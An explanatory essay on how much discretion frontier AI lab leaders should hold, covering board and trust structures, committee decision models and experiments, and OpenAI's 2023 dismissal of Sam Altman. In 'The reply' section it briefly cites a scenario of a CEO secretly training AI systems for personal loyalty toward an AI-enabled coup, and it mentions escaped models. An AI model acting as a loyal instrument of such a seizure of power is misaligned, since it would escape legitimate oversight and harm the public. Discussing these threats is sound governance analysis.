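# The case for concentrated executive discretion at frontier AI labs

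## Who decides at a frontier AI lab, and why some would leave it to the top

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, a division of Google. Each has a chief executive and someone above with the power to appoint a replacement. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unconventional legal structures because their founders feared that a company chasing profit would build AI unsafely. How much a lab's leaders may decide alone is therefore a question of public safety as well as business. Some people argue that one leader, or a very small group, should decide nearly everything, so that the lab can act fast, keep secrets and handle emergencies without first asking a board or a trust. Critics answer that this freedom is most dangerous when the stakes are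 highest.

### Who can do what

A company's shareholders own it. They ordinarily elect its board of directors, vote on a few large matters such as mergers, and can sue directors who breach their duties. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the biggest commitments, but it meets only occasionally. The chief executive handles almost all of the company's daily business. Each share usually carries one vote, though founders of technology companies often hold supervoting shares, which give them far more of the votes than their share of the company's value.

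OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's account of its own structure, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says this form gives directors legal latitude to weigh the effects on outsiders when they decide, for example, whether to deploy a system. But directors aren't obliged to use that latitude. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that a company can use the public purpose as a pretext and that the legal form will do little to stop it.

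OpenAI and Anthropic each give a body other than their investors a role in choosing directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* At Anthropic, the financially disinterested trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors, currently four of seven. The trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a goal rather than for the benefit of particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also receive advance notice of certain key actions by the board, but they influence a model's release mostly through the directors they elect.

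The dispute is over a few major decisions. A lab's leaders must decide whether to train a more powerful model, whether to release it and, if they keep it from the public, which customers or governments get access. They also decide how to guard it against theft, whom to tell about a security flaw, when to pause work, and on what terms to deal with a state. Some of these are go decisions, to train, release or use a system, and others are stop decisions, to halt or withhold it. If a board takes two weeks over a go decision, the lab loses that time and perhaps some ground to a rival, whereas the same delay over a stop decision lets whatever needed stopping continue for two weeks.

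OpenAI spells out who decides on a release more clearly than Anthropic does. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's written safety procedure, an internal group assesses a model's risks and the chief executive, or a delegate, decides whether it is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. On paper this is a structural check, meaning a legal power to block, reverse or punish a leader's decision, held by someone the leader does not control. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on such a question. Leaders also face informal checks, which have no legal force, such as staff threatening to leave or a partner threatening to withdraw.

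### Discretion, concentration and insulation

Discussions of "strong leadership" at AI labs tend to conflate three things. Executive discretion is the range of decisions a lab's leaders can make without anyone else's prior consent. Concentration is how few people share that discretion. Insulation is how hard it is to remove them.

Broad discretion and insulation from removal often occur separately. The hired chief executive of an ordinary listed company may have enormous discretion, hold it alone, and lose the job at the next board meeting. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, were in nearly the opposite position. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that those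 directors had authority over the brand's social mission while Unilever kept operations and finance, so they had narrow discretion but almost complete insulation.

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can, together with employees, overrule the trust. This arrangement insulates the founders as a group, but we can infer little from it about what the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may decide alone.

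A leader can also be hard to remove for reasons that appear in no legal document. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### The case in six premises

The argument for leaving decisions to a lab's top executives rests on six premises, three about what leaders need and three about how the people who oversee them fail.

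1. Speed. AI moves faster than boards do, and a lab that needs consent for each large step will fall behind rivals that don't. Jesse Fried, a Harvard professor of corporate law, made the point about Anthropic in an interview for Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*: having to win over the trust or its directors "can throw sand in the gears".
2. Secrecy. Some knowledge grows more dangerous with each person who has it. An unrepaired software flaw is one example, and a way around a model's safeguards is another. Everyone a leader consults is someone who might leak.
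3. Crisis response. In an emergency somebody has to give orders that others will follow at once. A divided committee can't do that.
4. Incompetence. Overseers may not understand what they oversee, and may misjudge the mission they are there to protect. McDonnell and Rozenshtein count this among the dangers of a board that answers only to itself.
5. Capture. An overseer may come to serve the people or interests it was meant to oversee. The lab needs money from investors and goodwill from partners, and its employees hold shares, so everyone an overseer meets has a reason to want the next release. A captured board gives the public false comfort.
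6. Destabilization. An overseer may act too boldly, damage the company and set back the very cause it meant to serve.

Fried and Reiter supply the best evidence for the sixth premise. They use "mission guardian" for a self-appointed overseer who can override investors for the sake of a mission, and they know of only three companies whose guardians have been sharply at odds with investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever securities by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Then in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. The directors had hurt investors and brought about the outcome they were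 trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did much the same when it dismissed Altman, but that interpretation depends on how far the board was motivated by safety.

Two failures in three cases is a high rate, but the sample is tiny, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had lasted two decades before it broke. (Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.) McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to a larger body of experience. In Denmark and elsewhere in Europe, foundations with self-perpetuating boards own ordinary businesses, and studies generally find that these perform about as well as comparable companies, often with less risk and more stability. Fried and Reiter would say that this misses the difficulty. They conclude that the foundation controlling Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, wants roughly what the company's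 investors want. A lab's overseers, by contrast, might one day forbid its most profitable product. That distinction seems right, and it means there are very few relevant precedents.

If all six premises are true, the first three support discretion, and the need for secrecy also supports concentration, but none of these three supports insulation. A leader who can order a shutdown tonight already has the speed, secrecy and command the argument requires, even if the board can dismiss that leader next month. Incompetence and destabilization could support insulation, because a foolish or reckless board does the most harm through its power to dismiss. Whether capture supports insulation depends on who has captured the board. A chief executive who has captured it has nothing to fear from it, but if investors have captured it, a leader who wants to give up revenue for safety has reason to want protection.

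Even if the overseers are bad, it doesn't follow that a lab should have a leader nobody can remove. Fried and Reiter object to guardians because they are "agents without principals", people who answer to nobody but themselves. A founder whose block of votes can't be overridden fits that description about as well. The remedy they favor is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, which makes the people in control easier to remove.

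Some writers base the case on leaders' character. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt compares how two labs dealt with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. OpenAI had the more elaborate corporate structure but did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic did. He credits "leadership conviction, not corporate form". The comparison covers only two companies on one occasion, and a leader's successor may not share that conviction. Fried's advice about guardians, as Gioino quotes it, was to picture successors "who are not as congenial", and it applies equally to chief executives.

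Some people who distrust boards still support oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spent years in failed talks with Google over a more independent structure for his lab, and came to believe that independent boards pursue their own agendas. Yet in July 2026 he proposed an industry-wide standards body with a majority-independent board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and later a model would have to pass before it could enter the US market. Hassabis evidently thinks most releases can wait a month, which weakens the argument that executives need sole discretion over releases in order to move quickly.

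### Hamilton's argument, including the other half

The classical source for the first three premises is *The Federalist 70*, in which Alexander Hamilton (1788) argued that the new American republic should have a single president, with no co-equal colleague and no council whose consent he needed. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" characterize the proceedings of one man more than those of any larger number. Hamilton also explained why committees stall. People often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, and once they have objected, they feel honor-bound to see it fail. He thought such quarrels were useful in a legislature, where they slow down bad laws, but saw no benefit to offset the harm they do in an executive, especially in war.

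The rest of the essay gets less attention. Hamilton listed unity, duration in office, adequate support and competent powers as the four ingredients of an energetic executive. He also listed two ingredients of safety, "a due dependence on the people" and "a due responsibility". He wanted a single executive partly to secure that responsibility. When several people share a decision, each can blame the rest, and he imagined one of them saying "I was overruled by my council." One person acting alone can't use that excuse, so the public knows whom to censure, remove or punish. This argument for concentration works only if the executive isn't fully insulated from the public. Duration in office does lend some support to insulation, but Hamilton's president would serve a fixed term and then face election.

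He even thought a council made sense for the king of England, who held office for life and could not be held to account, because the king's advisers would answer for their advice. By that reasoning, the argument for a council is stronger when a lab's leader is harder to remove.

Hamilton also thought power was "more liable to abuse, and more dangerous when abused" in the hands of a few people than in the hands of one, because an artful leader can easily unite a small group and the public watches a lone ruler more closely. He had in mind councils of six to a dozen. His reasoning counts against the "very small group" in the modern case, and also against putting much faith in a board of seven. And a lab's chief executive depends on no electorate. The nearest substitutes are shareholders, directors and trustees, whom the modern case would have him bypass.

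### The reply

Critics can grant that emergencies need quick decisions and still reject the case for executive discretion. Speed and secrecy help a mistaken or self-interested leader as much as one who is right, and secrecy also hides the facts others would need in order to object. The more powerful the technology, the more harm one person's error can do and the harder it may be to undo. Ordinary corporate oversight may also be too weak. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for political power, and that once a company has AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), its chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes a leader who secretly trains personal loyalty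 into successive generations of AI systems. That could end in an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using advanced AI in place of human supporters. On this view, the checks have to be in place before an emergency, because a leader in the middle of one will always have a reason to put them off.

### What to ask of each case

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and the facts differ from one episode to the next. Four questions bring them out.

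1. How fast did someone have to decide? If the answer is hours, the arguments from speed and crisis have real force. If it is weeks, a board could have met.
2. Whom did the leaders keep out? Hiding a software flaw from attackers is a different act from hiding it from one's own directors, and a good reason for the first may be no reason for the second.
3. Who could have stopped the decision? This covers legal powers and informal ones, and also whether the people who held them knew enough, early enough, to use them.
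4. What followed? The answer includes whether anyone could reverse the decision and what became of those who made it. A good result under an unchecked leader is weaker evidence than it looks, since it may owe more to that leader's judgment, or to luck, than to the absence of a check.

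## One decider or several, in theory and experiment

A board member who must approve every major release will stop some bad ones and hold up some good ones. Whether the lab gains depends on how often each person errs and how much harm the errors do. The economists Sah and Stiglitz built a simple model of this problem for two people in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) and extended it to any number in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

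Sah and Stiglitz imagine an organization that considers a stream of projects, some good and some bad. Each person says yes or no to a project, and sometimes rejects a good one or approves a bad one. Everyone is honest and wants the same thing, but people pass on only their verdicts, not everything they know. They call the organization a hierarchy if a project needs everyone's approval in turn, and a polyarchy if it needs only one person's approval.

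### A second signature on a release

Suppose a lab considers 1,000 releases, 100 of them unsafe. (These numbers are only illustrative.) A chief executive deciding alone approves 90% of the safe releases and 30% of the unsafe ones, so the public gets 810 safe releases and 30 unsafe ones. Now suppose the lab also requires approval from a second person, who judges independently and equally well. Of the releases the chief executive approved, this person turns down 81 safe ones and 21 unsafe ones, leaving 729 safe releases (81% of the original 900) and 9 unsafe ones (9% of the original 100).

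Let B be the benefit of a safe release and D the damage from an unsafe one. The average value per release considered is then:

- One decider: (0.9 × 0.90 × B) − (0.1 × 0.30 × D) = 0.81B − 0.03D
- Two deciders: (0.9 × 0.81 × B) − (0.1 × 0.09 × D) = 0.729B − 0.009D

The second signature gives up 0.081B and saves 0.021D. Before any cost of delay, it pays once D exceeds about 3.9B.

If an unsafe release can at worst embarrass the company for a week, D is probably below that level. If it can help someone carry out a biological attack, D is many times higher. With one decider, the lab's releases do more harm than good on average once D exceeds 27B. With two, the threshold is 81B. So when D is between 27B and 81B, this lab should release models only if two people must approve each release.

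The threshold also depends on how common unsafe releases are. If only one in a hundred is unsafe, the second person blocks far more safe releases for each unsafe one caught, and D has to exceed about 42B. This may explain some of the disagreement about oversight, since people who think today's models are nearly always safe can find a second approval wasteful even if they care just as much about safety.

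This model can also quantify the complaint that overseers are incompetent. Suppose the second person approves 60% of safe releases and 50% of unsafe ones, little better than a coin toss. This person blocks 324 of the chief executive's 810 safe approvals and 15 of the 30 unsafe ones. Requiring the second signature is then worthwhile only if D exceeds about 21.6 times B.

A captured overseer who always copies the chief executive changes no decisions, so requiring that second signature has no benefit, however large D is, and any delay it causes is a loss. If the overseer copies the chief executive half the time and judges independently the other half, the losses and the gains both halve. The threshold stays at 3.9B, but only half as much gain is available to offset the harm from delay. An honest overseer with the same blind spots as the chief executive may be worse. If the two people doubt different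 safe releases but miss exactly the same unsafe ones, the second signature blocks 81 safe releases and prevents no harm. A lab whose executives and directors all rely on one set of test results could be close to this case.

Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value because competitors act in the meantime, as in a race for a patent. If waiting for the second signature removes a tenth of the benefit of every safe release, the threshold rises from 3.9B to about 7.3B, and if it removes half, the threshold rises to about 21B. Delay therefore matters, which supports the argument from speed, but a large enough danger still outweighs the loss it causes.

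A lab can also shorten the delay by having reviewers work at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that a hierarchy, in which each reviewer waits for the one before, is the slowest of the arrangements they compare. A committee whose members all review a project at once is the fastest, although they spend effort on projects that a colleague would have rejected anyway. For example, directors' advisers could examine a model while the company's staff are still testing it.

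A third person makes more difference than one might expect. The table shows how often each rule produces a yes if everyone judges independently and as well as the chief executive.

| Rule | Yes, when yes is right | Yes, when yes is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both of two must agree | 81% | 9% |
| Either of two is enough | 99% | 51% |
| Two of three must agree | 97.2% | 21.6% |

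A majority of three approves more of the safe releases and fewer of the unsafe ones than the lone decider does. Sah and Stiglitz show that a large enough committee of such people would hardly ever be wrong, but that the cost of so many evaluations prevents this in practice. Once D exceeds about 11.6B, two people who must both agree do better than a majority of three, because they let through fewer than half as many unsafe releases.

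### Why stopping is different

The same table applies to decisions to halt if "yes" means "halt". Suppose each person orders a halt on 90% of the occasions that call for one and on 30% of the occasions that don't. If the lab requires both people to consent, it halts on only 81% of the occasions that call for it. If either person can order a halt, that share rises to 99%, but the share of unneeded halts rises from 30% to 51% of the occasions that don't call for one.

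If one occasion in ten calls for a halt, then in 1,000 occasions the either-person rule adds 9 needed stops and 189 needless ones. The rule is worthwhile only if missing a needed stop does more than 21 times as much harm as a needless stop. This seems plausible for many decisions at a lab. A pause in training, such as the one OpenAI ordered in 2026, loses time and money, but the lab can start again afterwards, whereas a stolen or escaped model may be impossible to get back. But if hospitals or network defenders depend on a model, switching it off hurts them immediately. One remedy is to let either person order a halt for a day or two and have a larger group decide whether to resume.

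The argument from speed also applies differently to halts. Giving a second person an independent power to halt adds no delay, because neither person has to wait for the other. The chief executive loses only the ability to continue over the other person's objection. The need to act quickly in an emergency is a good reason to let a leader halt without asking the board, but it doesn't justify denying the board its own power to halt. A company charter that required board approval for "all major safety decisions" would mistakenly slow down halts along with releases.

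### What the arithmetic omits

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone has the same aims. At a lab, the chief executive, investors, trustees and staff may want different things, and some of the hardest cases concern a leader who knows a decision is dangerous to others and wants it anyway. Such a leader's errors aren't random, and a second opinion from someone the leader appointed won't correct them.

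B and D in the calculation cover everyone affected, but a company counts mainly its own gains and losses. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, it will consider the second signature worthwhile only when the full damage exceeds about 39B, ten times the proper threshold. A sane, well-informed chief executive could therefore reject a check that the public should want.

Sah and Stiglitz also treat each person's error rate as fixed, yet a reviewer who knows that somebody else will check the same project may review it less carefully. They do show that members of a committee have no reason to vote strategically if each approves more than half of the good projects and fewer than half of the bad ones, as the chief executive in the example does. But that result doesn't cover how carefully members review a project before they vote.

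The calculation also leaves out secrecy. A lab would have to count the risk of a leak among the drawbacks of requiring a second signature. Finally, averages over 1,000 releases are a poor guide to a danger that can happen only once. If D includes the permanent loss of control over AI, or a seizure of power, later good releases couldn't make up for it.

### Committees in the laboratory

The model also leaves out conversation. People in a group can share what they know, or talk each other into something foolish. Groups are also thought to decide slowly. Alan Blinder, an economist, formed that impression of committees while vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested that impression on students, mostly Princeton undergraduates.

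One of their experiments used an electronic urn that began with half red balls and half blue, then switched to 70% of one color at a random point in the first ten draws. Players drew balls one at a time and guessed which color had become more common. They started each round with 40 points, earned 60 for a correct guess, and lost one for every draw between the switch and their guess, with a similar penalty for guessing too early. A hundred students played in 20 sessions, first alone, then in groups of five, and then in further rounds of each.

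Groups guessed right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%, so groups made about a third fewer mistakes. Groups waited an average of 6.60 draws after the switch and individuals 6.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority made practically no difference. The 2005 journal article *Are two heads better than one?* also reports that simple theories, such as the group following its best player, don't explain the results.

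The lack of difference between majority and unanimity counts against a literal reading of the screening model, which predicts that a unanimous rule would make groups more reluctant to act. Presumably the students talked until they agreed, whichever rule applied.

The other experiment was closer to real policy. Students saw quarterly unemployment and inflation figures for a simulated economy and set its interest rate. At some point demand rose or fell without warning, and they had to notice and respond. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) reports that at Princeton, groups averaged 88.3 points out of 100 and individuals 85.3. When Blinder and Morgan repeated the game with 252 students at Berkeley, the gap was wider, 86.6 against 81.1, and groups and individuals both took about 3.3 simulated quarters to respond. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees versus individuals*,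 also found that groups of five did better than individuals among students at the London School of Economics. They attribute part of the advantage to the group cancelling out one member's bad move, roughly as in the screening model, and part to members learning from each other.

The Berkeley experiment also tested leadership. Some groups of four or eight had no leader, and others were led by the member who had scored highest playing alone. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. In solo play, leaders had outscored the rest of their groups by 10.8 points on average. Yet groups with leaders did no better than groups without them, and were no faster. The average ability of the members predicted a group's score better than the leader's ability did.

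Practice may explain some of the groups' advantage. The students in the Berkeley experiment all played alone first, then together, then alone again, and their later solo scores were much better than their early ones. Those in groups of four with leaders averaged 85.2 when they went back to playing alone, slightly more than the 84.1 they had scored together, though they may have learned to play that well from the group.

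Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much evidence people wanted before they acted, not by how many minutes they took. That measure suits a central bank, which gets new figures every few weeks, but not a lab whose systems are under attack. The experiments suggest that groups aren't naturally more hesitant than individuals, but they didn't measure how long it takes to reach seven directors on a Sunday, brief them and get an answer.

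The students also faced none of a lab's other difficulties. They had one agreed goal, an exact score and no secrets to protect, and nobody had a fortune at stake in the answer. Blinder and Morgan think that leaders might matter more in a crisis, or where members disagree about their goals, and they wouldn't send out an army platoon without a commander. They also chose leaders for skill at the game, and a 90-minute session gave nobody time to earn the others' trust. Still, many of a lab's decisions require judging incomplete evidence, such as whether a model's test results show a dangerous ability. For those decisions, the experiments give some reason to prefer a group to a single decider, and to doubt that putting the group's cleverest member in charge adds much.

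### Powerful chief executives

Data from real companies are less artificial than a student game, but they have other problems. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) studied 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They reasoned that executives who share decisions usually compromise, so a company where one person decides should have more very good and very bad years.

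The study used three signs of a chief executive's power: having founded the company, being the only company executive on the board, and holding the other top titles too. After allowing for the company's size, age, debt, industry and other features, having a founder as chief executive was associated with stock returns about 22% more variable over time. Being the only executive on the board was also associated with more variable returns, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. All three signs predicted more variable returns in industries that give managers a lot of freedom, as frontier AI surely does, but power made virtually no difference in industries that give them little.

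Adams and colleagues tested whether risky companies choose powerful leaders, rather than powerful leaders making companies riskier. They used two facts that affect whether a founder is in charge but shouldn't otherwise affect volatility decades later: how many founders the company had and whether they had died. The link between founders being in charge and volatility became stronger. They also found that extreme results in the past didn't predict a later increase in the chief executive's power.

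On average, companies with powerful chief executives did no worse than others. This is good evidence against the claim that concentrated power is generally bad for a business, although the sample may make it look less harmful than it is. The researchers chose companies that were among America's 500 largest in 1998 and studied their earlier years, so the data would leave out any companies that powerful leaders had ruined before then.

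Adams and colleagues also looked at whether the chief executive helped to choose new directors, which ought to make a leader harder to remove. They found no connection between this and how variable companies' results were. They suggest that a chief executive's power over fellow executives may matter more than power over the board. Their evidence is therefore mostly about concentration of power, and it can't settle how far a leader should be insulated from removal.

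Defenders of strong leadership can point to later work by Gordon Phillips, a finance professor at Dartmouth. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Case for Powerful CEOs*, he found that powerful chief executives were more likely to succeed when their companies sold products in fast-changing markets. AI is one of the fastest-changing markets, so this would be a fairly strong point in favor of a powerful chief executive if the only question were how to make a lab profitable.

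But a public worried about catastrophe should care about variability even when the average is good. An investor can own shares in 300 companies so that gains offset losses, but the public can't spread its risk that way across a handful of frontier labs. Shareholders also can't lose more than they put in, so stock returns don't reflect harm to outsiders beyond what the company ends up paying for. The person in charge also changes, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, conclude that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized organization. This is partly because a very capable person at the top strongly influences who else gets appointed, as a bad one presumably does too.

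### The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. No other official has a legal veto, although military officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order. The usual justification is speed, because a missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and a president who wanted to fire land-based missiles before they were destroyed might have only minutes to decide. Even then the argument has limits, since American submarines would probably survive the attack and could retaliate later. The argument is far weaker for first use, when the president chooses the moment and normally has time to consult someone. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a law that would bar the president from striking first unless Congress had declared war and authorized the strike. It would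 not change the president's power to retaliate. Releasing a new model is much more like first use than retaliation, since the lab picks the date. A lab's nearest equivalent to incoming missiles is a theft or a system out of control, and the urgent order in those cases is usually to stop.

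## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. By the following Wednesday he had his job back and most of the directors had agreed to leave. The episode can support both the view that overseers will wreck a lab and the view that a lab's leader can become too powerful to oversee.

### The board and what it could do

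OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Four years later its directors moved the operating business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest, and by 2023 Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it. The nonprofit's directors still controlled both entities. They picked their own successors and, as Fried and Reiter explain, apparently had no obligation except to pursue the nonprofit's mission to build artificial general intelligence that is safe and benefits all of humanity. The company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

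Six people sat on the board. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three held no shares in OpenAI. Microsoft had no seat, despite its investment in OpenAI.

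Any four directors could therefore remove the chief executive. Altman had wide discretion over the business but hardly any legal protection against removal. He had no block of votes, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that his only stake in the company is indirect, through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run.

### Five days

At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with all the other directors except Brockman, and they told him they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board said he "was not consistently candid" with it but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the board expected "a seamless transition". The board had also removed Brockman as chairman but assumed he would stay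 at the company and report to Murati. He resigned within hours. Three more people then resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Microsoft got a few minutes' notice. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that he looked forward to working with Murati, but Microsoft privately pressed for Altman's return. So did other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital.

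Altman later testified that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reported. If so, they had doubts within a day, though they did not publicly relent until Tuesday. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

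Toner had a point, because the nonprofit existed to make AI go well and that mission did not require OpenAI to survive. But she was speaking to people who worked there, and staff soon cited her remark in a letter as evidence against the board, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

That weekend the directors considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side. He didn't know which company had approached the other.

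On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the livestreaming site Twitch and became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a memo to employees, the directors called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days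 earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because employees who resigned would have jobs waiting. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's testimony at a 2026 trial that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. He also said that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. "It all just doesn't disappear," he told the jury. OpenAI's largest investor could therefore survive the collapse that the executives were warning the directors about.

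The board gave in on Tuesday and announced Altman's return on Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, gained the right to send an observer to meetings. Taylor (2023) wrote that he intended to step away once the transition was complete, but he was still chair in 2026. Jurors that year saw texts from just after the dismissal in which Altman and Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed the new directors who would oversee Altman.

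### What the lawyers found

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long, but it has never released the full findings.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had accurately explained its reasons in November, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had rushed, giving key stakeholders no notice, making no full inquiry and never letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI.

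The lawyers found that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to fire him, but that the board had the discretion to do so. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took this to mean that the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim than the finding supports.

They also found that the decision came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary omits what Altman did to lose that trust, so outsiders can't judge whether the directors overreacted. The committee's members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he couldn't vouch for the investigation.

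On the day it published the summary, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three new directors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Under oath

More details about the dismissal emerged in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward a for-profit model went to trial in Oakland, California. Four of the people closest to the dismissal described Altman as not fully honest.

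Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being badly informed, and she inferred that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The same article reports that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, said the whole board had been extremely concerned about hearing nothing in advance. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.) Toner said no single act led to the dismissal. The directors described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

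McCauley had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could withstand pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023, she testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reports her hearsay evidence that, after the dismissal, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

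Murati's evidence is the most awkward for both sides. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "not always" after a very long pause, according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she didn't think the board had followed a process anyone could trust. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She added that the problems with Altman continued after he came back.

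Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He told the lawyers he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for unrelated reasons. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

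The memo had a serious weakness. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of its stories. One section was about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought the model needed to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had named several people the directors might want to question, but he hadn't spoken to them himself and didn't know of anyone else who had. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

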